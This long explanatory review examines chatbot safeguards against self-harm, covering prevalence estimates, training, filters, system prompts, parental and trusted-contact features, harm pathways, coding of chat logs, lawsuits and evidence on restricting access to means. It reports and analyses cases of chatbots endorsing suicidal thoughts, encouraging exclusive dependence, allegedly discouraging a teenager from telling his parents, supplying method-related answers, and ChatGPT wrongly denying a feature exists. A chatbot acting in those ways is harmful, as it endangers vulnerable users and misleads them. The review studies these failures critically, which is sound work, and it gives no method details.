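# Matching chatbot self-harm safeguards to the pathways by which harm occurs

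## Chatbots, self-harm and the kinds of safeguard in use

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada at any hour, call 111 in the United Kingdom, or look up a line in another country through the Find a Helpline directory.

Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them for help with homework, recipes and cover letters, and some tell chatbots that they want to die. The companies that run chatbots have responded with safeguards, a term for any training, filter, product feature or rule intended to stop conversations from making self-harm more likely. These safeguards vary widely, from refusing to describe a method to showing a banner with a phone number or emailing a parent.

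### Terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It ranges from a passive wish to be dead, with no thought of acting on it, to active thoughts with a plan and intent to act. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, whether or not the person wants to die. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury when there is no wish to die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, treats self-injury and suicidality as distinct but connected. It identifies earlier attempts and earlier self-injury as the most reliable signs of later risk, though most chatbots have no access to that history.

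A good reply to someone who self-injures differs from a good reply to someone with suicidal thoughts. For self-injury, one well-tested therapy teaches other ways of getting through an intense feeling. For suicidal thoughts, a clinician may work with the patient on a written safety plan that lists warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. A person can also move toward crisis and back within a single conversation, and nobody can predict well who will act on suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even trained people using validated questionnaires assess risk imperfectly, and software that sorts messages by risk faces the same difficulty.

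ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, while companion chatbots, such as Replika and many of the characters on Character.AI, offer an ongoing emotional relationship. Users do not keep to these separate uses. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes a 29-year-old woman who used ChatGPT to edit her résumé and set it up as a therapist named Harry, using a prompt circulating on Reddit. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her human therapist had not known she was suicidal.

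### How many people have these conversations

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. News reports often cite this figure, but it leaves out users who only hint at planning or intent and those who wish to be dead but show no sign of either. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

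The number of people this share represents depends on the number of users, which has grown. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, multiplied the share by 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. In August 2026 NPR used 900 million, in line with the total in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and got more than 1.35 million. Both estimates use the share from October 2025, so they differ only because of the growth in users. A September follow-up by NPR (2026) on a new ChatGPT crisis feature still used the 2025 data.

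OpenAI warns that the conversations are so rare that small changes in how they are measured can change the estimate substantially, and it expects its numbers to change as its methods mature. Headlines tend to omit these warnings. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

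Many more people use chatbots for emotional support without being in crisis. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports on a survey of American 13- to 17-year-olds in September and October 2025. Of these teenagers, 12% said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% said they had had casual conversations with one. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools for mental health, but that question also covered other tools, so the two surveys' results are not directly comparable.

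### One message and the places where a safeguard can sit

An hour into a conversation, a user might write that their family would be better off without them. The message does not mention death, but believing that one is a burden to others is a recognised warning sign, and several kinds of safeguard could respond to the message.

Training is the first safeguard, because it shapes the model's habits before the user types anything. OpenAI describes a five-step cycle in which it maps possible harms, measures them, checks the definitions with outside experts, retrains the model and adjusts the product, then measures again. The company writes detailed guides to good and bad replies, and more than 170 clinicians helped by drafting ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. On a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 complied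 with these guides 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. Because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI also wrote the guides used to judge the replies, and clinicians rating the model's replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The app's developer then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. It can tell the model how to respond to distress, and the developer can change it without retraining the model. It applies only to that app, so another company that builds on the same model through an API, the programming interface for outside developers, writes its own. In a companion app, the system prompt may also give the character its personality.

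A risk detector, which is either a classifier or a judgement by the model itself, may also assess whether the conversation shows a risk of self-harm. Its central difficulty is that few users are at risk, so even an accurate detector can raise more false flags than correct ones. If 1,500 of a million users show real signs of planning or intent, which is OpenAI's proportion, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else would raise 1,350 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. A company can tolerate false flags that only bring up a banner with a phone number, but they are more serious when they trigger a message to someone's mother.

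A flag can also change which model answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently. This routing depends on the detector, so if it classifies the remark about the family as ordinary sadness, the usual model answers.

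Some safeguards are features of the app and can act regardless of what the model writes. ChatGPT has reminders to take a break during long sessions. Global News reported in August 2026 that parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive safety notifications in some high-risk situations. The features a user gets can depend on age. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to a separate teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

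In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, a feature for adults that involves other people in the response to self-harm risk. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious possibility of self-harm, it warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, with a target of under an hour. The contact receives a notice, without a transcript, only if the reviewers judge the risk serious. Each of these steps can fail. NPR found in September 2026 that the sign-up process did not mention the feature, that it did not work in voice conversations, and that when a producer asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT at first replied that it could see no such feature.

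As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or put the user directly in touch with a human helper, even after human review. OpenAI gives privacy as its reason for not involving the police.

The law affects chatbot messages only indirectly, by requiring companies to build safeguards or publish protocols. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) exists because of California's law on companion chatbots. Under the protocol, Inflection's chatbot Pi is to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support and point them to local crisis services. A second California law, Adam's Law, takes effect in July 2027. Its requirements cover crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*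 (2026).

### What companies do now

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published in June 2026, sorts company responses into six common types of intervention. These range from crisis hotline referrals to techniques borrowed from therapy, such as "grounding", which directs a distressed person's attention to their immediate surroundings. The primer, by Saltz and Leibowicz, also compares companies one by one, using public documents as they stood in February 2026.

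| Company and product | Documented response to self-harm, February 2026 | Age rules and teen protections |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Classifier that triggers a crisis banner; automated audits to reduce agreement with hopeless thoughts | Adults only |
| DeepSeek | No public policy on self-harm | Refers to national age laws |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Filter for dangerous content; redirection to crisis resources when a prompt scores as high-risk | Parental controls for age 13 and under |
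| Meta (Llama) | Separate safety classifier; blocking or banners at the choice of the outside developer | Company-wide approach to teen safety |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic validation, grounding exercises, direction to hotlines and professional care | Teen protections |
| xAI (Grok) | Ban on promoting or facilitating self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | Minimum age of 13; "Kid's Mode" |

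OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact and the teen version. In an August 2026 statement in Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that it uses expert-informed training and classifiers that bring up support in real time. Character.AI, which the table does not cover, stopped letting minors talk directly with its chatbots in November 2025, as Tuquero reported.

A chatbot's written policy does not reliably predict its behaviour. Gemini's policy is to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Yet the primer reproduces a Gemini reply to a question about self-injury, also from February 2026, that went on to offer a list of coping exercises. The filter may not have rated the question as high-risk.

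People disagree about how much a chatbot should do after it gives a user a crisis line number. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation can itself do harm by abandoning the user in the middle of a crisis. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Lizzie Irwin of the Center for Humane Technology, two organisations that campaign on technology's effects, told Tuquero that companies should remove chatbots' ability to engage in conversations about mental health crises at all. The two sides disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Ending the conversation leaves some users with nobody to talk to, but continuing it may be part of the problem for a user who has stopped talking to other people.

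### Why "has safeguards" says little

Conversations with a chatbot can contribute to self-harm by supplying information about methods, by endorsing a wish to die, or by taking the place of other people. A safeguard against one of these pathways may have no effect on the others. Nearly every company in the table can say that its chatbot has safeguards, but readers learn little from that claim unless they also know which pathway each safeguard interrupts.

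Tests of ChatGPT's teen version in October 2026 show that safeguards within one product can perform very differently. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, drew on more than 4,000 prompts and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The product gave testers no instructions for suicide or self-harm, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which they judged that a crisis referral was due. The Los Angeles Times reported that parents' accounts received only a handful of alerts after conversations that lasted up to an hour. OpenAI disputes the findings and says that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. That would weaken the result on alerts but would not explain the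 missed referrals, which do not depend on a parent's account.

A reply can also do harm without containing anything a filter would catch. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested a range of deployed chatbots with simulated users, including a suicidal teenage girl. In one case, the chatbot's emotionally attuned replies would have passed a test of warmth alone, but they deepened the user's dependency and made suicidal thoughts seem normal.

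In the best-known lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to Tuquero, Torney objects that naming a hotline while the conversation continues does not interrupt overdependence. The company's count and the parents' allegation could both be accurate, because ChatGPT could have made those referrals and still encouraged suicide in the replies between them.

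## Telling the harm pathways apart

A harm pathway is a series of steps by which conversations with a chatbot could make self-harm more likely. The three main pathways involve method information, endorsement and dependence. A safeguard works only if it interrupts a step in one of these pathways, so it is useful to list the steps before asking what a particular safeguard would have changed.

### The steps in each chain

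The method-information pathway begins with someone who is already thinking about self-harm. The chatbot gives them practical information, whether or not they asked for it, which makes acting easier and removes an obstacle that might have delayed or stopped them. This can happen without their wish to die growing any stronger.

Endorsement strengthens a user's wish or plan to die. The user expresses the wish, a plan, or a belief that supports one, such as the belief that nobody would miss them. The chatbot agrees, encourages the user or makes death sound beautiful, and the user takes this as confirmation from something that seems knowledgeable and kind. A chatbot can acknowledge the pain behind the wish without endorsing the wish, for example by accepting that someone feels worthless without agreeing that they are.

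Harm from dependence takes longer to develop, and every message may look harmless. A user finds a chatbot easier to confide in than people and returns to it more and often, until the habit is hard to stop or crowds other people out. The user then has less company, and friends and relatives who might have stepped in hear less and have less chance to notice that something is wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this process in experiments, which are mostly relevant to session limits.

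Other pathways exist, including some that involve delusions or secrecy, and a single conversation can move a user along several at once.

### What theories of suicide add

Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)* (Klonsky and May, 2015) cites a worldwide study that found that for every person who had attempted suicide, two or three had seriously considered it without attempting it. Depression and hopelessness predict suicidal thoughts well, but they do little to predict which people with those thoughts will act on them. Many psychologists now explain suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts as separate processes.

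The interpersonal theory started this approach. Thomas Joiner introduced it in 2005, and *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) set it out in detail. According to the theory, the most dangerous form of suicidal desire arises when two states of mind occur together and the person feels hopeless about both. Thwarted belongingness is loneliness and the lack of relationships in which people care for each other. Perceived burdensomeness is the belief that one is a liability to others, mixed with self-hatred. Even someone in both states will rarely make a lethal attempt, because suicide is frightening and painful. A lethal attempt also requires acquired capability, a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain that people develop through repeated painful or frightening experiences.

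Endorsement fits most naturally with perceived burdensomeness. A user who writes that their family would be better off without them is expressing that state. Van Orden and colleagues hold that such beliefs are mistaken in the vast majority of cases, and that therapy can change them. A chatbot that agrees therefore strengthens a belief that a therapist would try to weaken. The theory also treats burdensomeness as a state that rises and falls over time, so the same reply could matter more when the feeling is stronger.

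Dependence bears on belongingness, and the theories differ on the role belongingness plays. In an earlier study by Van Orden's group, people who scored very high on thwarted belongingness had no more suicidal thoughts than others unless they also felt like a burden. In Klonsky and May's theory, suicidal thoughts begin when someone's daily life is painful and they see no prospect of improvement, and the thoughts stay moderate as long as connection to life outweighs the pain. They argue that many people with suicidal thoughts do not lack connection. On either theory, a chatbot that crowds out other people would be most dangerous to users who are already struggling, and might do little to raise the risk for the rest.

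The theories also suggest different answers about whether a chatbot could supply the missing connection. Klonsky and May count attachment to a job, a project or an interest as connectedness, so by their definition attachment to a chatbot might help keep someone invested in living. For Van Orden and colleagues, belonging requires mutual care. In their account, one sign of thwarted belongingness is the feeling of not being a support to anyone, and a chatbot does not need support. Both papers predate today's chatbots, and neither settles the question.

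Method information has no obvious place in the interpersonal theory, because acquired capability concerns fear and pain rather than knowledge. Klonsky and May include it by dividing the capacity to attempt suicide into a dispositional part, which is largely inborn, an acquired part like Joiner's, and a practical part that includes knowledge of means and access to them. In their survey of 910 American adults, each part predicted whether someone had ever attempted suicide, even after accounting for suicidal thoughts. But the survey asked about past attempts, so some people may have gained their knowledge in the course of an attempt.

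Tsai, Lari and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of Suicide in a Prospective Study*, addressed that problem by following 190 psychiatric inpatients in Canada. Practical capability at the start predicted later attempts, while the acquired and dispositional parts of capability were less predictive. However, only 102 patients completed every assessment, and just 15 of them made an attempt. Another ten who missed assessments had returned to hospital with suicide attempts. The study measured practical capability with only two items on knowledge and access, and patients' answers to the two were nearly interchangeable, so it cannot show whether knowledge, which is most of what a chatbot can supply, raises the risk without access.

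The evidence in the wider literature is no stronger. Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework*, reviewed 90 studies of adults and found too few on practical capability to draw conclusions. They also cite earlier reviews that found weak or mixed evidence for acquired capability. There is even less evidence for teenagers. A systematic review, *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, found that no one had tested the interpersonal theory as a whole in that age group. The theories help identify where a chatbot's message might have an effect, but they are much weaker evidence that it does.

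These theories concern suicide, and Van Orden and colleagues treat self-injury without intent to die as outside their main subject. However, Klonsky and May list self-injury among the experiences that build acquired capability for suicide. Information that helps someone injure themselves could therefore add to their later risk of suicide, even if they don't want to die when they ask for it.

### Coding a record

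To find out which pathways a set of conversations contains, someone has to go through it message by message. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, wrote a codebook for a related purpose, and it makes a good model. Each code comes with a definition, a list of things to exclude, and examples that do and do not fit. A coder can work through the harm pathways in a similar way:

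1. Read each chatbot message together with the few messages before it. Moore and colleagues gave their coders three. A sentence that is harmless in a discussion of a novel may be dangerous after a disclosure.
2. Ask which step of which pathway the message advances, and write down both. Mark messages that work against a step as well, such as a method refusal or a crisis referral. Most messages will do neither.
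3. Give a message every code that fits. In Moore and colleagues' codebook, a plea not to stay alone with thoughts of self-harm appears as an example of acknowledging feelings and again as an example of discouraging self-harm.
4. Ask what would have changed had that message been different, and keep the answer separate from the codes.

The table applies this to some invented replies to the user who writes that their family would be better off without them.

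| What the reply does | Pathway it advances | What a different reply might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that the user feels like a burden and asks about suicidal thoughts | None | Little; this reply gives the user an opening to say more |
| Agrees that the family would cope better | Endorsement | The user's belief would have gone unconfirmed |
| Tells the user that nobody else understands them so well | Dependence | The user would have had one reason fewer to avoid their family |
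| Agrees about the family, claims a special understanding and gives practical information about self-harm | All three | Refusing the information would have left the agreement and the claim in place |

The last column matters most for choosing safeguards, but it is also the least certain. Two coders can agree that a reply endorsed a plan and still disagree about whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind. It helps to specify the alternative reply, because a flat refusal, a crisis referral and a question about how the user is feeling could lead to quite different conversations.

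Coding message by message catches only what the chatbot wrote. If a user discloses suicidal thoughts for weeks and no reply suggests telling someone, the coder has no single message to mark. Dependence may also be visible only in the growing length of the conversations, or in how seldom the user mentions other people. The coder therefore needs to reread the whole record at the end, looking for what is missing and what has changed.

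### What 19 users' logs contained

Moore and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, collected the chat logs of 19 people from users or family members who reported that chatbots had caused psychological harm. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats that the researchers could trace to a model were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. There were too many messages to code by hand, so a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message against whichever of 28 codes applied to its sender, and the researchers checked a sample.

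The researchers found moderate agreement, measured with kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. On 560 sampled messages, each coded by three people, kappa was 0.613 among the human coders and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The human coders agreed far more on whether a chatbot had discouraged self-harm (0.928) than on whether it had facilitated self-harm (0.479), though each of those figures comes from only 20 messages.

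Because suicidal messages are sensitive, two of the researchers read all 81 that the model had flagged and confirmed 69. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the chatbot could do more than one of these within the three messages.

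The 9.9% figure, which news reports are likely to repeat, is the least reliable of the three. It represents about seven cases. The two researchers checked the users' suicidal messages by hand, but the model labelled the replies. When people checked ten messages it had labelled as facilitating self-harm, they confirmed only three. Those ten came from the logs as a whole, and the label may be more reliable straight after a suicidal message, where the context is clearer. Even so, the true number could be well below seven. The other labels were more accurate, with people confirming seven of ten for discouragement and five of ten for acknowledging feelings. The model may also have missed suicidal messages, particularly euphemistic ones, and the two researchers reviewed only those it had flagged.

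The codes do not correspond exactly to the harm pathways either. Moore and colleagues use one code for a chatbot that provides methods, instructions or encouragement, so the 9.9% includes both method information and endorsement. Their code for discouraging self-harm covers refusing to provide methods, giving reasons to live and suggesting safer ways to cope. Anyone choosing between safeguards would want to split both codes, because training a model to withhold methods will not necessarily stop it from encouraging self-harm.

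The logs contain more evidence about dependence. In the average participant's log, 7.7% of chatbot messages were coded as claiming a connection with the user that other people lack. Sixteen of the 19 users repeatedly described feeling alone or cut off. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, but this is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn romantic.

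These percentages don't describe chatbots in general. The researchers recruited through a support group, a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth, and they accepted only people willing to report harm and share their conversations. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. A user who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, got a sensible answer and phoned a friend had no reason to take part. Only three participants sent more than four suicidal messages each, so a few users account for much of the 69. One of the 19 participants died by suicide, but the researchers had no diagnoses or clinical outcomes beyond what they learned from the logs and participants.

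### Three cases

The allegations about Adam Raine touch all three pathways. His family's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. His father told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that ChatGPT had become his son's closest companion within a few months. He said it always validated Adam and insisted that it knew him better than his own brother did (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, Associated Press). If the logs contain that last claim, it is the kind of message to code as dependence. "Coaching" could mean practical information, encouragement or both, and a coder would need to read the messages to tell which. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) at the Crisis Text Line, adds that a chatbot discouraged a 16-year-old from telling his parents about his suicidal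 thoughts. The review does not name him, but the details match this case, and the claim remains an allegation.

OpenAI, which denies responsibility, points to ChatGPT's repeated crisis referrals. Coding the record in order would show the messages around each referral, which a simple count would not. This matters because a referral does much less if the next message discourages the user from talking to his parents than if the following replies support it.

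Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had been talking to companion chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024 over his death. She alleges that he became increasingly isolated from real life as he engaged in highly sexualised conversations with a chatbot. According to O'Brien, she testified that the company designed its chatbots to seem human, win his trust and keep children endlessly engaged. Most of these allegations concern dependence, and the relationship that allegedly displaced other people was the product's main attraction.

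Zuromski and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, again without a name. In their account, the chatbot discussed suicide with the boy at length over several months and never encouraged him to speak to his family or a professional. This is also an allegation, but if it is true, the failure was partly in what the chatbot didn't say, and could be found only by reading the whole record. A filter for information about suicide methods might have had nothing to block.

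Sophie Rottenberg's case is different because her parents chose not to sue, and NPR saw her conversations with ChatGPT, which run to nearly 1,800 pages. She told ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist named Harry, that she was having suicidal thoughts. It called her brave for telling it and gave her a plan that included seeking professional help, writing a safety plan and calling 988. A coder would find little to object to in that reply, because it acknowledges her distress without endorsing suicide and refers her to people who could help.

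Yet she had not told anyone else how bad things were, including her therapist. She lived with her parents, who had found her the therapist and saw her every day, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. She had people to confide in but confided in the chatbot instead. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships, and that she might be alive today. If Reiley is right, this is a form of dependence that almost no check of single replies would detect, because the harm came from confiding in a chatbot instead of a person, and hardly at all from what the chatbot wrote in that reply. NPR does not know whether she ever contacted the crisis line.

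### Why cases cannot show cause or frequency

Reiley may be right, but no one can prove it from the log. People hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2003 study of psychiatric inpatients who died by suicide, in which more than 78% had denied any suicidal thoughts when they last spoke to the people caring for them. Without a chatbot, Rottenberg might have told her therapist, or she might have told nobody. Coders have to make this kind of judgement in the fourth step of the coding procedure, and there is no way to check it for any one person.

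The order of events also cannot show whether the conversations caused harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot more and more in the weeks before a suicide attempt may be getting worse because of the conversations, talking more because they are getting worse, or both. Theories of suicide make it plausible that a chatbot does harm by agreeing with someone who feels like a burden, but they cannot show how much that reply contributed compared with an illness, a family conflict or a lost job.

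Cases are even weaker evidence of how often chatbots do harm. They come to light because somebody died and a relative, journalist or lawyer then read the messages. When a chatbot persuades someone to ring a friend, there is no lawsuit and usually no news story. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among that many people, some would die soon after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the number of deaths, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who did not use chatbots, or who used them differently.

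Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbot conversations affect their suicide risk or whether they seek help.

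## Refusing to give information about methods

Method refusal means declining to give information that would help someone carry out self-harm. It interrupts the method-information pathway at the point where the chatbot would answer. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, Ryan McBain, a health policy researcher at RAND and Harvard Medical School, treats this as the least a chatbot should do. Method refusal is also fairly easy to test, because a researcher can send a question and read the reply.

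### How a refusal comes about

Most of the habit comes from training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. It decides what counts as appropriate using people's feedback on how Claude should act and data based on the company's own idea of Claude's character.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), states that the assistant must not "encourage or enable self-harm", which covers both endorsement and information about methods. In one of its examples, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary item, which would be a routine question on its own. The approved reply expresses concern and points the user to help, but doesn't say where to buy the item.

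Refusal training used to teach models to answer or refuse requests mainly according to the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach for GPT-5, which judges the answer instead. Training rewards helpful answers, including those that help indirectly by offering a safe alternative, and reduces the reward in proportion to how unsafe the answer is. A model trained this way can withhold a dangerous detail and still respond to the rest of a message. GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and its remaining failures were less severe. These results cover such requests in general, so they are only indirect evidence about self-harm.

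Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what the user writes (input filters) or what the model writes (output filters), and either kind can block a reply. Some classifiers, like the one behind Anthropic's crisis banner, only add something to the screen. A filter can also flag a question that the model still answers. In 2025, journalists working on Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* asked ChatGPT a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT removed the question as a possible breach of its usage policy but still answered it in detail.

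The app's system prompt can also make up for weaknesses in training. In a 2026 system card, the report a company publishes on a model's tests, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by updating its app's system prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the app's safety instructions helped Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt.

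### The case from restricting access to means

The main argument for refusal comes from research on means restriction, which changes places, products or sales rules to make the means of suicide harder for a whole population to access. It saves the most lives if suicidal crises are short and if people who cannot use one method do not switch to another.

Suicidal crises seem to be short. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. The participants rated their thoughts repeatedly over 42 days, giving 20,255 observations. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than desire. A person's current intent helped predict their intent for the next two to three hours, while current desire helped predict desire for about 20 hours. The measured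 durations depend on how often researchers ask. Severe suicidal desire appeared to last 9.5 hours when the questions came hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they came every ten minutes.

People can move from suicidal thought to action even faster. *Emergency Room Validation of the Revised Suicide Trigger Scale (STS-3)* cites a study in which the time from first suicidal thought to attempt was as short as ten minutes. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people who had survived an attempt described the decision as sudden. These are memories from a small group, and people who planned for longer may be missing from it because they were more likely to die.

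There is much more research on whether restrictions work. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. One high-quality review pooled 12 studies of physical barriers and found that deaths at the protected sites fell by about 91%. Another examined bans on a class of hazardous products. In its better studies, suicides involving those products fell by 28% to 61%, and suicides overall fell by 7% to 45%. The overall figure matters more because it would not improve if everyone switched to another method.

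Some people do switch to another method or place, however. After changes to one household product, deaths by other methods rose in eight of 13 countries and fell in two. One analysis found 44% more deaths at places near the protected sites, although deaths at the sites themselves fell by 86%. Another found no statistically significant increase at other sites, but its margin of error ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so displacement remains possible. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and most of the underlying studies were observational.

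*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports a review of 62 evaluations of one group of restrictions. Deaths by the restricted means typically fell by 1.18 per 100,000 people, but the overall suicide rate typically fell by only 0.09. This gap does not prove that people switched to other means, because many other things affect the overall rate, but it suggests caution about how many lives any single restriction saves.

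A person may also try again later. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* warns that studies can overestimate the benefit of preventing a suicide today if the underlying problem goes untreated. Even so, the evidence suggests that many people who meet an obstacle do not find another way.

### Does the argument carry over to information?

A chatbot's refusal closes only one source of information, unlike a physical barrier, which stops anyone who reaches it. Live Science found that conventional search engines could return similar material, some more easily than others. A study commissioned by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, examined more than 37,000 results from five search engines and found that 22% led in one click to content that glorified or gave instruction in self-injury, suicide or eating disorders.

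That percentage comes from searches in which the researchers deliberately looked for harmful content, sometimes with coded terms, so it doesn't describe what someone would find in an ordinary search. STV News reports that they did not use the search engines' safe modes, and that about one in five results led to help. How available this material is may also change, since Ofcom expects search services in the UK to act against illegal suicide and self-harm content.

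It is also unclear how much information about methods raises the risk by itself. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* lists both knowledge of lethal means and their availability as apparent risk factors for suicidal behaviour, but the two are hard to separate, as in Tsai and colleagues' study of Canadian inpatients. Information is of little use to someone who can't obtain the means, and someone who already has both the information and the means may not need to ask.

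UK records of young people who died by suicide show the same difficulty. According to *Online harms?*, 68 had searched the internet for information about methods. Of those, 21 died by a method they had searched for and 12 by a different one, and the records did not show which method the other 35 had looked up. The 21 deaths are consistent with information contributing to suicide, but also with people looking up something they had already decided to do. Those who searched had higher rates of isolation, illness and previous self-harm than those who did not, so the two groups differed in more than their searches.

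Information could still matter by making it easier to substitute one method for another. In *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, clinicians suggested that some patients went online to find a replacement for a method they had used before. If means restriction saves people partly because they have no second plan ready, a chatbot that supplies one could undo some of the benefit, even if the information were public.

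A chatbot can also gather scattered facts, fit them to what the user has disclosed and answer follow-up questions immediately. Someone using a search engine has to do more of that work, and the extra time might matter when intent lasts only a few hours. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's refusal delays or prevents an attempt, so the case for refusal rests on an analogy with restricting physical access to means, which has stronger evidence behind it. That analogy may be enough to justify withholding the most dangerous practical details, because few people have a legitimate need to get them from a chatbot. The argument is weaker for general questions, where refusal turns away more people with legitimate needs and probably prevents less harm.

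### RAND's test of apps and APIs

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tested when chatbots answer prompts about suicide. The team, led from the American research organisation RAND, used 30 prompts from an earlier study. Thirteen clinicians (three psychiatrists and ten psychologists) had rated how risky it would be to answer each prompt directly, on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

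In March 2026, the researchers sent each prompt to five models (GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout), 100 times through each model's public app and 100 times through an API. This produced 30,000 responses. The API requests had no system prompt, which makes them close to a worst case. A third-party product whose developer adds safety instructions would probably fall between the API and app results.

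A response counted as direct if it gave specific information or guidance related to the question. Refusals, deflections and general safety messages counted as nondirect. GPT-4o mini sorted the responses. It agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300, but on only 90% of the sampled responses to high-risk prompts.

| Clinicians' risk rating | Number of prompts | Direct answers in apps | Direct answers through APIs |
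|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Medium | 10 | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| Low | 5 | 98.0% | Almost 100% |
| Very low | 4 | 99.1% | 100% |

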